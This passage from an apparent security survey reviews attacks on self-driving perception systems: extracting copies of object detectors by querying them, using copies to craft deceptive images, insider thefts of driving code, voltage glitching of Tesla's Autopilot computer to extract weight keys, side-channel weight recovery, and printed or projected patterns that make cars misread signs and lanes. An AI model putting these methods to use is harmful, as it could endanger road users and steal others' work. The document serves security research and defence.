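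The victim model misses some objects and detects others that aren't there, so the attacker tries to correct these mistakes before using its output as training labels. To remove false objects, the attacker discards detections with low confidence. Each class has its own confidence threshold, which rises as detections of that class become more numerous. To recover missed objects, the attacker runs the substitute on the same image at several sizes. For each detection, they find the best-matching box at every size and measure how much it overlaps the detection, using intersection over union (IoU). The lowest IoU becomes the detection's score, so a detection whose best matches have an IoU of 0.9 at one size and 0.7 at another scores 0.7. The attacker adds the detection to the labels if its score exceeds a set limit.

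This correction makes the copy detect objects more accurately but imitate the victim model less closely. It can add a label to the copy's training data for a pedestrian the victim missed, and the copy then learns not to make that error.

**Results.** Li and colleagues trained their victim models for driving on nuImages, a public collection of street images, and took the attacker's image pool from BDD100k, another such collection. They measured performance by mAP@50, a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall and all classes at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. "Extraction performance" is the copy's mAP@50 divided by the victim's. The table gives the results for driving images at 10,000 queries. YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and Fast R-CNN is an older, slower design.

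| Victim | Substitute | Victim's mAP@50 | Copy's mAP@50 | Extraction performance | With random images instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.579 | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 69.7% | 55.3% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 0.794 | 0.576 | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 0.742 | 0.552 | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 85.0% | 67.0% |
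| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 0.719 | 0.543 | 75.5% | 61.1% |

The paper's main claim is an extraction performance of over 70% with 10,000 queries. Five of these six pairings exceed 70%, but only two of the six do on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where results range from 64.9% to 80.7%.

A high percentage is also easier to reach when the victim is weak. The Fast R-CNN copy is the worst detector of the six, but it has the highest percentage in the table (85.0%) because its original was also poor. Knowing the victim's architecture helped little, since a copy of YOLOv7 built on YOLOv5 was slightly better than one built on YOLOv7 itself. The researchers conclude that good query images matter more than knowledge of the victim's design. The last column supports this only partly, because even random street images gave 55% to 70%.

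Increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 25,000 improved the copy's performance, but it levelled off at about 86%. An attacker who cares only about common classes, such as pedestrians, gets a better copy with the same number of queries.

Extraction saved only about 320 euros of computing. On two graphics cards, training the YOLOv5 victim took 80.5 hours and making its copy took 27.8. The difference is about 105 processor-hours, priced here at the 3 euros an hour assumed for training costs above. The attacker saves mainly by not paying people to draw boxes around objects in the training images.

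Li and colleagues did not test whether their copies help deceive the victims, and there is reason to doubt it. They measured how well the copies matched hand-drawn boxes, not how well they matched the victims. They also write that the copies don't learn enough about the victim's decision boundary, the line at which a small change in the input flips the output. An evasion attack has to push an image across that line.

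### Bosch's two copied models

Lekkala and colleagues at Bosch used a copy of a pedestrian detector to attack the original. The copy reached an IoU of 85.7%, against 96.1% for the original. They describe a black-box setting in which they queried the original with synthetic images.

Synthetic queries are a surprising choice, because Li and colleagues argue that detectors typically return nothing for images unlike their training data, which leaves the attacker without labels. A generator that learns which images produce detections, as in *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023), might get around this. The Bosch paper does not describe its synthetic images in enough detail to show whether they avoid the problem, and it omits the number of queries and the name of the pedestrian dataset.

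The team also copied the traffic sign classifier, which had a test accuracy of 97% on the 43 classes of GTSRB. For the black-box attack, they queried it with images of random square blobs, and the copy reached a top-5 accuracy of 91.69%. For the grey-box attack, they added noisy versions of 3% of the original dataset's images, and the copy reached 94.47%.

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. A copy that ranks "stop" fourth for a stop sign counts as correct, although a car that acted on its best guess would not stop. Random guessing would score about 12%, so the blobs clearly transferred knowledge. But the paper describes the original's 97% only as "test accuracy". If that is the share of correct first guesses, subtracting the copies' top-5 figures from it would not show how much accuracy the copying lost. The grey-box attacker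 also starts with part of the victim's dataset, which is easy to get if the dataset is public and much harder if it is a carmaker's private one.

The copy of the pedestrian detector scored 10.4 percentage points lower than the original, a loss of 11% of the original's score, according to the paper's figures. AIShield's *Securing AI Systems* (2021), the sales slides with the 2-million-euro estimate, put the loss below 4% and the time under two hours.

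The gap could come from different measures or different runs. For example, a detector that draws slightly loose boxes around every pedestrian has a lower IoU but still counts as finding them all at a threshold of 0.5. Neither document specifies the measure or run behind the 4%, and the paper gives no duration to compare with the two hours. The 85.7% is also ambiguous, because the paper gives it "with respect to" the original's 96.1%. It could be the copy's overlap with hand-drawn boxes, which would measure accuracy, or with the original's boxes, which would measure fidelity.

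AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), a later document from the same product, has similar problems with its numbers. It describes a grey-box attack that used 500 queries to copy a model that divides images into regions. The original had an IoU of 77% and the copy 58%. The report gives the "relative IoU" as 58% on one page and 28% on another, although the copy's score divided by the original's is 75%. It rates the risk as low and recommends no defence, so the product doesn't rate every model as easy to steal.

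### Why a copy helps to deceive the original

The Bosch team made its deceptive images with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss, which grows as the model's output *f*(*x*) gets further from *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* is the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1, so each pixel value is shifted by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

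For three pixel values with gradients of 0.2, −0.05 and 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, the changes are +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05. If the loss changes roughly in proportion to the pixel values, it rises by about 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.013. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values, though, and the small increases from each add up.

Computing the gradient requires the weights, because the calculation runs backwards through every layer of the network. Without them, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and watching the score, but this would take 3 million queries for an image of that size. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but still many. If the interface returns no scores, most of these tiny changes would have no visible effect.

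The attacker has all the copy's weights, so they can compute the gradient of *g* in one backward pass, without querying the victim, and use it in place of the gradient of *f*. Lekkala and colleagues describe this as moving from a black-box to a white-box setting, although the attacker has white-box access only to the copy. The attack works on the victim to the extent that the two gradients point in the same direction.

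In their experiment, 7% noise fooled the original detector when they made it on the copy, and 5% was enough when they made it on the original itself. The attack through the copy therefore needed 40% more noise, a difference they call minuscule. These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the copy matches the original, assuming that the loss changes in proportion to the noise, that all pixels matter equally and that both attacks raise the loss by the same amount. If the copy gives the right direction for a share *a* of the pixels, the wrong ones cancel part of the effect and leave 2*a* − 1 of it. Setting 7 × (2*a* − 1) equal to 5 gives *a* = 6/7, so the copy would have the right direction for about six pixels in seven.

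The paper does not define "7% noise". If it means 7% of the full brightness range, each pixel value changes by up to 18 steps out of 255, which people may notice as grain. The paper also does not report the number of images tested or the attack's success rate, so the result shows that copying a model and using the copy to deceive the original can work, but not how reliably.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the copying helped, because the Bosch team didn't try making the same kind of noise on a free pedestrian detector. Some of that noise might have deceived the original model too. The comparison could have shown whether extraction lowered the required noise to 7% from, say, 15% or from only 8%. In the second case, an attacker would have had little reason to copy the model.

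### Recent attacks mostly skip the copying

No extraction attack on an object detector or a driving model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Surveys still treat the threat as current. Gupta and Passerone include it among the attacks on vehicle vision systems, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes extraction as a step towards adversarial inputs. But recent experiments on driving models have used other methods to deceive them.

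An attacker can use a public model as it is. Liu, Liu and Tao (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used a ready-made vision-language model to work out which misreadings of a scene would be most dangerous, and report that their attack outperformed existing methods by 13.43% on average. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered driving videos using LanguageBind, a published model that links video and text. They relied entirely on the attack transferring to the victim models, without training a substitute on those models' answers.

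*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that transfer attacks weaken when the attacker's model and the target have learned to drive differently. Extraction is meant to remove this difference. The same paper dismisses query-based attacks as too slow for a moving car, but that objection concerns attackers who query the victim during the attack. An attacker with a copy has already done the querying and can prepare the attack offline. *UniAda* (2026) considers offline preparation with knowledge of the whole model the most dangerous case.

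Other attackers query the victim directly without building a copy. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a detection and altered those. Their attacks used only the position and label of each bounding box, and were comparable to or better than other black-box methods. Direct querying may be simpler than copying the model for an attacker who wants to alter a few particular images. A copy becomes worthwhile when the attacker needs many attempts, since attempts on the copy require no queries to the victim.

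### A car on the road does not take queries

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues complain that papers on attacks against self-driving cars often don't state what access the attacker has, which makes it hard to judge whether an attack is feasible. The Bosch paper has this problem. It describes a car's front camera feeding a model and reports that the team simulated this process with synthetic inputs, but it doesn't explain how an outsider would get such inputs into the car.

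Without an interface for querying the model directly, even a modest number of queries takes too long. At ten images a second, 10,000 queries to an online service take about 17 minutes. If each query means placing an object by the road and waiting ten minutes for a suitable car to pass, they take 1,667 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour days. Two million queries would take 38 years, even working around the clock. A software update partway through would also leave the attacker with data from two different models.

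An owner can do better by recording the road and the car's display together, which provides a kind of label for thousands of scenes. But the display shows a simplified picture after tracking and fusion, with no confidence scores, and the owner can't choose the scenes. Active learning, which partly explains why the attack by Li and colleagues succeeded, would be difficult under those conditions.

The owner also has the computer that runs the model. WPI's *Data-Free Model Extraction*, the project page for the study by Truong and colleagues, argues that extraction threatens models on devices more than models in the cloud, because attackers can typically query a device without limit or extra cost. At 36 images a second, the rate of recent Tesla software, 10,000 queries would take less than five minutes, assuming the attacker can feed images to the model and read its outputs inside the car. An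 attacker who has got past the hardware's protection to do this may be able to copy the weights directly, which would reproduce the model exactly.

The study closest to a real vehicle, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, copied a different component, the filter that works out a car's position from satellite navigation, LiDAR and motion sensors. An author of the version used in Baidu's Apollo driving system told them that tuning it took a specialised team more than six months. They fed recorded sensor data from Korean cities and motorways to a filter they had built, then tried to recover its settings with three levels of access. An attacker with full access to the data inside the car produced a copy whose position estimates differed from the original's by 3 to 9 centimetres. For an attacker who could read only the sensors and the driving commands, the difference was 1 to 4 centimetres. For an attacker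 following in another car, which the researchers simulated by adding noise to the recordings, it was 0.6 to 5.7 metres.

The attack needed just 25 seconds of driving, but that figure does not apply to perception models. The equations of such a filter are public, and the researchers reduced the unknown settings to 13 numbers, whereas a detector has millions of weights. The effect of distance probably does apply to perception models, since an error of several metres makes the follower's copy useless for keeping a car in its lane.

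Query access is easier to get before a model reaches the road. A supplier that lets a carmaker test a detector on the carmaker's own images has to return bounding boxes, and probably confidence scores, for thousands of images. Online vision services offer similar access to any customer. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) describes an attack that slows a detector by making it detect many objects that aren't there, and reports that the attack also works on Google Cloud's public vision services. If a car used a detector from such a source with few changes, an attacker could copy the model by querying that source and prepare the deception without going near the car.

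## Taking models and data through insiders, intrusions and hardware

Someone who can reach a model's files can copy the model itself instead of querying it to build an imitation. An employee may already have access to the files, an intruder may find them on a poorly protected server, and a car owner has a copy in the car's computer.

### What engineers took when they changed jobs

Anthony Levandowski led Google's LiDAR engineering team until he resigned without notice in January 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019) alleges that he had downloaded circuit board schematics, instructions for installing and testing LiDAR, and an internal tracking document. Uber agreed to buy his new company and hire him. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, became suspicious when a supplier sent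 it, apparently by mistake, a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over about 14,000 files. The companies settled in February 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million, without a verdict on whether Uber had used the designs.

William Alsup, the judge in that case, also recommended a criminal investigation, an unusual step according to Arkansas Online. Levandowski admitted downloading thousands of files but pleaded guilty to only one of 33 counts, which concerned a document of weekly status updates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail For Trade Secret Theft From Google* also reports a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he served any of his prison sentence.

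US prosecutors have charged three engineers from Apple's car project, which the company has since abandoned. One of them, Xiaolang Zhang, took a 25-page document with schematics of a circuit board. After he resigned, Apple examined his network activity and found a marked rise in the last three days (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets*, 2018). He allegedly moved 24 GB of data to his wife's computer (Hearing, *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee*, 2022). He pleaded guilty to one count, and a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft*, 2024).

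A colleague saw the second engineer, Jizhong Chen, taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in a secure workspace, according to Caixin Global's *Second China-Bound Apple Car Worker Charged With Data Theft* (2019). Prosecutors accused him of taking more than 2,000 files. He pleaded not guilty, and NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that his case was still pending in February 2024, five years after his arrest.

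The case against Weibao Wang comes closest to the theft of a complete driving system. The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023) cover the entire source code of Apple's self-driving project, its tracking software, two planners, the system architecture and descriptions of the hardware. Wang's work on software that speeds up labelling gave him broad access to the project's databases. About 2,700 Apple employees could open at least one of them.

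Apple found Wang's downloads in its access logs in May 2018, a few weeks after he left. According to one count, he copied the source code in August 2016, five months after he joined and more than a year before he accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company. If that date is right, a check of only his last few weeks of activity would have missed the most valuable item. The charges remain unproven because Wang flew to Guangzhou on the night agents searched his home.

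In a civil case, Tesla accused its former engineer Guangzhi Cao of stealing source code for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Before he left for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, Cao uploaded the code to his iCloud account, among 300,000 files and directories (Pandaily, *Tesla Settles Two-year IP Dispute with Former Engineer Cao Guangzhi*). He admitted the upload but said he had tried to delete the code before leaving and had never passed it on (CnEVPost, *Tesla settles with former engineer it accused of stealing Autopilot source code*, 2021). The settlement included an apology and what Ren, in the South China Morning Post, calls a token payment.

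A neutral expert compared Tesla's and Xpeng's source code and found no Tesla technology in Xpeng's system. InsideEVs' headline, *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*, overstates this finding, because such a comparison can detect copied code but may miss an idea that an engineer has rewritten.

Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, was working with Nvidia on a parking system when it discovered that one of Nvidia's engineers, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, had its source code. Moniruzzaman had previously worked for Valeo. According to Valeo's complaint, he accidentally showed the code to his former colleagues while sharing his screen on a video call in March 2022. A German court convicted him in September 2023 and fined him 14,400 euros. Valeo sued Nvidia in California that November. Nvidia had already told Valeo that it had no interest in the code, and the German conviction does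 not establish whether Nvidia benefited from it.

| Engineer | Admitted or proved | Alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | Downloading thousands of files; theft of one status document | Theft of LiDAR designs |
| Zhang | Theft of a hardware design | Transfer of 24 GB of project data |
| Chen | No conviction as of February 2024 | Theft of more than 2,000 project files |
| Wang | No conviction | Theft of source code, planners and hardware descriptions |
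| Cao | Copying source code to a personal account | Theft of the code for Xpeng's benefit |
| Moniruzzaman | Taking Valeo's business secrets | Use of Valeo's source code at Nvidia |

None of these cases centres on trained weights or recordings used for training. Most of the copying took place between 2015 and 2018, when self-driving cars relied more on hand-written code, so later thefts may look different. The 24 GB that Zhang allegedly moved could hold a network of 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the size of the weights would not protect them from theft.

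An archive of recordings is much harder to steal. A car with 13 cameras records 234 GB an hour by the earlier estimate, so 1,000 hours of driving fill 234,000 GB. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 22 days without a break. An insider would therefore have to select the most useful recordings, such as those of rare events, which the company has probably already separated for its own training.

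Insiders can copy files for months. In a recent case outside the car industry, Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account for almost a year. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He received a sentence of one day short of 12 months on the remaining counts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding is appealing.

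The prison sentences in these cases ranged from 120 days to 18 months. The penalty in the thief's calculation described earlier also includes lost careers and legal costs, which may deter an engineer more than a few months in prison. The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate, because court records include only people whose employers noticed the theft.

### Data left open on servers

A company can also expose its data by mistake. In December 2024, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left data on about 800,000 electric cars accessible in Amazon's cloud. For about 460,000 of those cars, the location records were precise enough to show where people lived, worked and parked. An informant had alerted the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, which told Cariad so that the company could secure the data.

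Toyota announced a larger exposure in May 2023. A misconfigured cloud system had left data on 2.15 million customers in Japan open for about ten years. The data included vehicle identification numbers and records of where the cars had been and when. Toyota also found that recordings from road-facing cameras, which it collected for a service to businesses, had been open to outsiders for more than six years.

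Neither leak exposed a driving model. Location data is of little use for training a detector or planner, though Toyota's road recordings could be more useful. Both companies said they had found no sign of misuse, but Toyota could rule it out only with complete access logs for the whole period.

An intruder may also reach the driving computer through the car's own connections. In *Over the Air* (2018), Tencent's Keen Security Lab described compromising a Tesla remotely and working through its internal network to the Autopilot computer. The demonstration is old, and we can learn little about current cars from the flaws it used, but it shows that an attacker does not always have to open the car to get at what is stored there.

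In 2026 evaluations, AI systems completed longer hacking tasks on their own than systems from a year earlier. This suggests that intrusion is getting cheaper, because an intruder may need less skilled labour, but the evaluations do not measure the cost of breaking into a particular carmaker's network. Defenders can also use the same systems to find and close security gaps, and a storage server that anyone can read was already easy to exploit without them.

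### What researchers got out of Tesla's computer

Outsiders who own a car have unsupervised access to its computer for as long as they like. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* that the hardware will therefore have limited physical protection. Researchers at TU Berlin demonstrated a possible consequence on a real driving computer.

When Tesla's Autopilot computer starts, it checks its software's digital signature and runs only programs that Tesla has signed. Researchers got past this check with voltage glitching, a fault injection attack that very briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage, which can make the chip miscalculate. If the error occurs at the right moment in the check, the computer accepts software it should reject, and the attacker gains root access, meaning full control of the system.

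The team first demonstrated this at the end of 2023 in *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress. They extracted program code, user data and a key that identifies the Autopilot computer to Tesla's servers, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reports that they also recovered a video with GPS coordinates that a previous owner had deleted. Anyone who sells or scraps such a car may therefore hand over recordings with it.

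In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. It worked in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at 33 attempts a second. They measured this rate on only one chip, but found that the attack was mostly the same as before and that Tesla had added no new protection against it.

Tesla protects the weights separately. The car downloads them in encrypted form, and the computer decrypts them only inside secure memory used by its neural network processor. Tesla also sends the decryption key in encrypted form. But once decrypted, the key passes through the memory of a different processor, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. They consider two other keys, built more deeply into the chip, to be safe.

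Someone with this key and the encrypted files should be able to decrypt the weights of the whole network. The researchers call the attack a threat to Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but they do not report a decrypted network or a working copy in their slides. They extracted the key, and it is a small inference that an attacker could use it to obtain a complete driving model.

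A rival who completed that step would still have to adapt the weights to another car. Someone who wants to deceive a Tesla has an easier task, because the copied model can run on the same kind of board as the original.

Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* puts the cost of the tools at 600 euros. The team bought its board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. The price of this equipment leaves out the largest expense, the work of specialists who had to find out how the computer starts and where it stores its keys. After that, repeating the attack on another board of the same type takes much less effort.

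The same access has legitimate uses. Kühnapfel and colleagues point out that it lets outsiders look for privacy violations and security flaws, and examine the computer after a crash without relying on Tesla's account. They expect manufacturers to close off this access.

### Reading weights from a chip's radiation

A side-channel attack leaves the chip running normally, unlike voltage glitching, which makes it misbehave. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered network parameters from the electromagnetic emissions of two Nvidia Jetson computers, small boards for robots, cameras and similar devices. Earlier side-channel attacks on graphics processors had recovered a network's architecture but not its parameters.

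The attack relies on the way a processor computes a convolution, the main operation in many image networks. The result is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights,

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The processor builds up the total through a series of partial sums, each of which depends on the previous sum and only one or a few weights. The chip's emissions vary slightly with the number of ones in the binary form of each partial sum. An attacker who knows the inputs can therefore guess a weight, predict how strong the emissions should be for each input, and compare the predictions with the measurements.

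Suppose the first weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker measures the chip while it processes the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, which contain 2, 2, 2 and 4 ones in binary. If it is 5, the products are 5, 10, 15 and 25, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. The measured signal strengths, in arbitrary units, are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 3.8. Their correlation is 0.996 with the counts for 3 and 0.17 with the counts for 5, so the weight is almost certainly 3. The attacker then knows the first partial sum and can repeat the procedure for the second weight.

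A real chip runs many calculations at once, and their emissions mask the signal. The researchers therefore needed up to 20 million recordings for the older board, the Jetson Nano, which took ten days to collect and another day or two to align. Testing the more than 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight then took six minutes of computing. The newer Orin Nano used 8-bit weights and needed at most 3 million recordings, which took a day to collect.

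They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, a public image classifier, on the Jetson Nano, and 316 from its first layer on the Orin Nano. They had filled the network with random weights for the 16-bit test, so the experiment shows that the method can read weights but not that anyone has stolen a useful model with it.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) cites the study as evidence that even closed-source platforms such as Nvidia's are vulnerable. The study shows this only for individual layers. Horvath and colleagues write that extracting a complete model would take more computing resources than they had, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

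A rough calculation shows why. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, which at six minutes each would take 530,000 hours of computing. At the 3 euros an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about 1.6 million euros, close to Bosch's estimate of what its detector cost to develop. Many processors can share the work, and cheaper ones might reduce the cost considerably. But at the same rate, a driving network with a billion parameters would take 100 million hours and cost 300 million euros.

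Eight-bit weights, which suit fast processing in a car, also make the attack harder. Beyond the first layer, each partial sum on the Orin Nano depends on four weights at once, so the attacker has to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Carefully chosen inputs could cancel three of the four weights. This worked for a single-layer network, but Horvath and colleagues have not yet shown that it works deep inside a larger one.

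The attack also requires knowledge of the network's architecture, an identical device to practise on and a probe placed close to the opened chip. A larger processor might need several probes. The attack therefore does not extend to a full driving model at present, and a thief who has a Tesla board would do better to try to extract the encryption key.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Cost to the thief | Completeness of the copy | Risk of detection |
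|---|---|---|---|
| Employee copies files | Very low | Exact, possibly with code and documents | Substantial: logs, colleagues, later use |
| Exposed server | Very low once found | Exact, but only what is stored there | Depends on the owner's logs |
| Intrusion into a protected network | Varies widely | Exact, if the intruder reaches the right files | Depends on monitoring |
| Fault injection on the car's computer | About 600 euros for tools, plus skilled work | Probably all the weights; no training archive | Very low |
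| Electromagnetic measurement | Weeks of measurement and enormous computing costs | One or two layers so far | Very low |
| Queries to an online service | Thousands of queries or more | Approximate | The provider can see the queries |

The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has tested all these routes against the same model. For cars that people can buy, fault injection looks best for a thief who wants only the weights, because the thief can work in private on a board they own. A Waymo robotaxi belongs to its operator, so a thief would have to steal its computer, and the operator would notice the theft.

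An employee can take things that are not in any car, including the training code, the labelling tools and the results of failed experiments. A rival developer may value these more than the weights. An attacker who wants to make a Tesla misread a sign needs only the discarded board from the scrap dealer to start.

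## Printed and projected patterns that mislead cameras

The Bosch team misled its pedestrian detector with noise computed for each image. An attacker on a street can't edit what the camera records, so they have to change what is in front of it, usually by printing a pattern and sticking it on a sign. As the car approaches, the pattern takes up more of the image, the angle shifts and the light may change. The printer also gets some colours slightly wrong. A pattern that misleads the model from only one position is unlikely to affect a moving car.

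### How an attacker optimises a patch

The attacker first chooses an error, such as the model reading a stop sign as a speed limit. They also need a model whose gradients they can compute, which may be a public model or a copy of the victim model. They place a draft pattern on pictures of the sign at many distances and angles and in different light. They then measure how far the model's outputs are, on average, from the chosen error, and adjust the colours to reduce that average. A computer repeats this until the pattern stops improving.

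Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, expressed this as a single formula. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the pattern δ that gives the lowest value of

λ‖*M* · δ‖ + *N*(δ) + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M* · δ)), *c*)

The last term makes the pattern fool the model. In it, *f* is the model, *c* is the wrong class the attacker wants, and the loss *J* is small when the model's answer is close to *c*. *T*ᵢ moves, tilts and scales the pattern to match the sign in image *x*ᵢ. The images include photographs of signs and versions that a computer has cropped, brightened or distorted.

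*M* is a mask with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere, so the pattern can take the shape of a few stickers. ‖*M* · δ‖ measures the size of the changes, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping them small. *N*(δ) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every printable one, so an exact match adds nothing to the penalty.

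For example, suppose one pattern has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.1 at 10, 20 and 30 metres, and another has losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the wrong class, that confidence is 90%, 90% and 5% for the first pattern, and 74%, 67% and 61% for the second. The first pattern works better at 10 and 20 metres, but its average loss is 1.1, compared with 0.4 for the second. Minimising the average loss therefore favours the second pattern, which works at all three distances.

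Hiding and appearing attacks use the same averaging with a different loss. In a hiding attack, the optimisation lowers the detector's confidence that there is a sign, ideally below the detection threshold. In an appearing attack, it raises the detector's confidence that a poster is a sign.

### The stop sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was 95.7% accurate on the German signs that Bosch later used, with US stop signs replacing the German ones.

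In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres. In the driving test, they filmed it with a smartphone from a car approaching at up to 32 km/h and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the speed limit they had chosen and labelled the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

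| Alteration | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. In one stationary image, LISA-CNN assigned a confidence of 0.37 to the false speed limit label and 0.31 to the correct stop sign label.

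The experiment was also easier than attacking a car. The researchers had full access to both classifiers, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped the images less carefully, the stickers made LISA-CNN output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 60%. Counting any wrong answer, the rates were 90% for LISA-CNN and 100% for GTSRB-CNN.

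Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify several images and take a majority vote. An attack that succeeds in 84.8% of images would win such a vote almost every time. But later tests showed that production cars do not necessarily combine detections this way.

### Projected light and altered lane markings

An attacker can also project a pattern onto a sign and switch it off afterwards. *SLAP* (2020) tests this on a stop sign against two object detectors and two sign classifiers. The researchers used five indoor light levels, from 120 to 600 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface), and also drove past a sign outdoors. Their projector could add about 800 lux of white light. The brighter the surroundings, the fewer colours it could produce on the sign, which limits the attack to dim conditions.

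An attacker can get around this limit by reflecting sunlight. Gupta and Passerone report that Hsiao and colleagues used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h. This attack depends on the position of the sun.

Attackers can alter lane markings as well as signs. Tencent's Keen Security Lab misled a Tesla on Autopilot into the wrong lane by placing a few small stickers on the road where there was no lane line, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also describes a night-time test in which researchers misled a Tesla Model S with false lane lines projected from a drone.

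Neither method needs a pattern optimised for a particular model. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) presents an optimised alternative, a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the visible lane lines unchanged. The 2021 study found this patch more effective than false lines, but considers the weakness to simple false lines more severe because the patch requires white-box access and more work to put in place. Both Tesla tests predate the single network that Tesla introduced in 2024, so they are poor evidence of how its current software would react.

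### Thirty attempts to hide signs from production cars

By 2024, several studies had reported sign attacks that transferred between research models, but only two had tried such an attack on a production car, and each used a single vehicle model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four vehicle models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025.

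The four cars come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers call the cars C1 to C4 and do not reveal which one they left out or which result belongs to which car. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, so there were five functions to attack.

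Wang and colleagues tried three hiding attacks on each function: a later version of RP2 for object detectors, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with help from the original researchers. On the models the patterns were designed for, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE succeeded about as often as the originals (60.5% against 63.5% for RP2, and 98.7% against 98.8% for FTE). The rebuilt SIB succeeded more often than the original, at 84.5% against 60.5%.

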